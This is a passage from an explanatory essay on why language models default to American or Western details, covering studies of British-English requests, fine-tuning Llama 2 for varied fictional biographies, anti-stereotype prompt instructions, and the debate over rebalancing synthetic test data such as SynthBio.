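A more specific request can fail too. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, asked ten models to answer questions in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English". A program compared short phrases in each answer with their frequencies in American and British books, then classified the answer as one or the other. Some of the questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the others from ELI5, where people ask for simple explanations. The table shows the percentage of answers classified as American for six of the models:

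| Model | Natural Questions, "English" | Natural Questions, "British English" | ELI5, "English" | ELI5, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79 | 45 | 77 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 47 | 69 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75 | 42 | 73 | 40 |
| Falcon3 7B | 74 | 66 | 66 | 63 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74 | 70 | 73 | 67 |
| Velvet 2B | 73 | 69 | 71 | 68 |

The larger models moved a long way towards British English, while the smallest barely moved, even though StableLM comes from a British company. In a test on news articles, the program misclassified about 10% of British passages as American. GPT-4o's 45% is far higher, although short answers may be harder to classify than news.

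This experiment concerns spelling, vocabulary and phrasing. A model could write "colour" throughout and still describe a character who attends Harvard, so the percentages don't measure how often models add Western details. They do show that asking a model for something other than its default may only partly remove that default.

Nayeem and Rafiei also looked for the source of the preference. American forms outnumbered British ones in all six large text collections they checked that are used for initial training, and in all 21 datasets used for later training. Of the 28.9 million American or British forms they found in the later-training data, 76% were American. All ten model versions they tested gave lower probabilities to sentences with British forms than to the same sentences with American forms.

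The preference runs in the same direction at every stage, which fits the explanation that models repeat what is common in their training text. But nobody tested this by changing the text and retraining a model to see whether the preference went away.

### Training a model to vary its answers

A model can also be repetitive without being especially Western. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 for 1,000 random sketches of fictional, notable people. Of these people, 284 were named Evelyn, 966 were female and 764 were born in 1985. The software sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the repetition came from those probabilities.

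The most common birthplaces were Paris, with 305 people, and Tokyo, with 267. Stockholm, Mumbai and Singapore followed with 32 or 33 each. Two of these five cities are Western, and none is American.

American cities are absent even though the prompt's one worked example was a man from Cambridge, Massachusetts, so the model evidently didn't copy the example's country very often. Few-shot examples may still be a source of SynthBio's Western details, because a single example is a weak pattern and SynthBio's prompts had more.

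To make the answers more varied, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model, which means that they gave it a little extra training. For each prompt they chose a set of acceptable answers and a target share for each one, then trained the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −(p*₁ ln p₁ + p*₂ ln p₂ + … + p*ₖ ln pₖ)

Here p* is an answer's target share and p is the probability the model assigns it. Suppose the target is half Paris and half Nairobi. A model that gives Paris 90% and Nairobi 10% has a loss of 1.20. If it gives each city 50%, the loss falls to 0.69, the lowest possible value. Ordinary training on one correct answer rewards a model for concentrating probability on that answer, while this loss penalises it for giving too little probability to any answer on the list.

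The extra training was light. Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that leaves the original parameters alone and trains small additions to them, amounting to less than 0.1% of the model's size. They made two versions of Llama 2 for the biographies. For one, the training consisted of simple tasks, such as naming a random fruit or a random African country. For the other, they used 210 sets of biographical attributes with roughly balanced genders, birth years and birthplaces. Each version then invented 1,000 people:

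| | Original Llama 2 | Trained on simple tasks | Trained on balanced attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 966 | 762 | 487 |
| People with the most common birth year | 764 | 211 | 39 |
| Most common birthplace | Paris, 305 | Mumbai, 35 | Choloma (Honduras), 16 |
| Effective number of birthplaces | 14 | 161 | 395 |

The last row is calculated from the published entropies. Training on fruit and dates made the birthplaces more than ten times as varied by this measure, but left three-quarters of the people female. Training on the balanced attributes also made the numbers of men and women nearly equal.

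Zhang and colleagues ran the strongest experiment on any of the remedies, because they used the same prompt and underlying model throughout. Raising the sampling randomness instead would have needed an extreme setting, at which models tend to write nonsense. Scores on a general test of writing and reasoning changed little after the training on simple tasks.

The experiment covers birthplaces but not universities or prizes. Zhang and colleagues print five descriptions from the version trained on simple tasks. One is of Yuna Jolin, a singer from Seoul whose listed profession begins "Grammy Award-Winning". This shows that more varied birthplaces don't rule out American prizes, though it isn't a clear mismatch, since Koreans can win Grammys. Another describes Robert Chomsky, who has the birthday and theories of the real linguist Noam Chomsky, so some of the variety may come from real people.

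Later studies suggest that fine-tuning can make models more Western without narrowing their answers. Companies fine-tune most models to follow instructions, and Mor-Lan and colleagues compared open models before and after that stage. US bias was higher afterwards in every model family. The tuned models also gave more answers per question, and this increase closely tracked the increase in US bias (correlation 0.95). The models were adding more countries to make their answers helpful, and the United States was often one of them.

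Biographies leave little room for extra answers, so this effect may not carry over to them. Nayeem and Rafiei found that the preference for American word forms was also stronger after this later training in all five model families they compared. They measured that preference on fixed pairs of sentences, so it can't come from listing more countries.

### Instructions and editing

Adding a sentence to the prompt is much easier than fine-tuning. Le Jeune and colleagues tried three versions of their story prompt on 23 models. One had no instruction about fairness, one asked for a story "with a focus on fairness and objectivity", and one told the model to be unbiased and not to rely on stereotypes.

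They then counted associations, meaning pairs of attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as expected, such as high income and being Jewish. A panel of people in Britain had rated which ones were harmful. The results include only associations that appeared in at least two models:

| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
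| Don't use stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

An instruction forbidding stereotypes reduced the total number of associations by 17%, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, but that change is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The instruction also introduced new associations: 82 of the 327 that appeared under it had not appeared under the neutral prompt.

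Le Jeune and colleagues describe the second instruction as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but its wording doesn't mention diversity. This vague request for fairness had no measurable effect in the experiment, but a request for characters from many countries might still work.

The count of associations can't measure a Western default either. It depends on this ratio, called the lift:

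lift = P(attribute B | attribute A) / P(attribute B)

If a model made 90% of its characters American in every occupation, a character's occupation would not help predict their origin. The lift would be 1, and the study would record no association. A model could also lower its count of associations by making all of its characters more alike. Measuring the Western share would require counting the characters' origins under each instruction, and Le Jeune and colleagues don't report those counts.

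Human editing has worked better when the editors knew what to fix. A third of the people planned for SynthBio were non-binary, but only 9% of the unedited biographies mostly used "they", compared with 23% in the final version that Yuan and colleagues published. Some of the increase may come from raters discarding drafts, but the raters also had specific instructions about pronouns, which they apparently lacked for universities and prizes.

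Editors also need to know what an ordinary life looks like in the country concerned. Ochieng and colleagues had researchers from the communities check the profiles behind their stories. Local knowledge very probably helps, but the size of the benefit is unknown because neither project counted mismatches before and after editing or compared local editors with others.

### Should fictional people match the real world?

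Conditional sampling and fine-tuning both need a target, and choosing one is partly a value judgement because the loss formula works equally well with any target. To get realistic English first names, Zhang and colleagues drew 200 from records of 2022 US births. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a model trained on those names learns American naming habits along with variety.

One view is that test data should mirror the material a system will process. If a company wants to summarise English Wikipedia, a test set drawn from Wikipedia predicts how many mistakes its readers will see. But such a test reveals few of the system's failures on people whom Wikipedia neglects. Yuan and colleagues rebalanced their test data instead.

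The best-known failure of rebalancing involved images. In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, after requests for German soldiers from 1943 had produced Black and Asian people in uniform. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

Critics of rebalancing sometimes treat this as an argument against the whole idea, but it applies to only part of it. A request for "a soldier" leaves the person's background open, and somebody has to decide which mix of people to show. A request for a German soldier in 1943 settles most of that. The same distinction applies to biographies:

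P(nationality and university) = P(nationality) × P(university | nationality)

Changing the first factor gives a dataset more Kenyans without making any of them implausible. Changing the second to suit a quota, for example by giving equal numbers of Kenyans degrees from each continent, would repeat Gemini's mistake. SynthBio's mismatches have the same fault, though they were unintended.

Leaving the second factor realistic also has a drawback, because it reproduces historical imbalances. A realistic table for nineteenth-century scientists would contain very few women, too few for a researcher who wants to test whether a model handles "she" correctly. An unrealistic number of women does no harm in a pronoun test, but it would be a serious error in a simulation of nineteenth-century science.

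Another objection is "diversity-washing", or making data look diverse without the substance. A dataset with 40 nationalities sounds international, so a company could cite good results on it instead of collecting material from the countries concerned. This objection is strong against SynthBio as published, because of its Western details, but it would be weaker if people from each country had checked the infoboxes.

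Yuan and colleagues propose using SynthBio as a challenge set alongside WikiBio, not as a substitute for it. The same model can score quite differently on the two. Human raters gave biographies written by a T5 model, an older relative of Flan-T5, an average faithfulness score of 3.16 out of 4 on WikiBio and 3.7 on SynthBio. We can't infer from this gap how the model treats different nationalities, because WikiBio's infoboxes are also messier and describe real people.

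Scores for each nationality would be more useful than one score for each dataset, because anyone could then apply the target they prefer:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the model's score on one nationality, and each w is that nationality's share of the target. Suppose a model describes 95% of Americans correctly but only 60% of Kenyans. Its overall score is 91.5% if the target is 90% American and 10% Kenyan, and 77.5% if it is half American and half Kenyan. People who disagree about the weights can still agree on the score for each nationality.

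A balanced dataset makes this possible because it contains enough Kenyans for a reliable score, while a random sample of Wikipedia might contain only a handful. But the weights can't make up for people who are missing altogether, and SynthBio's list of nationalities doesn't include Indian or Nigerian.
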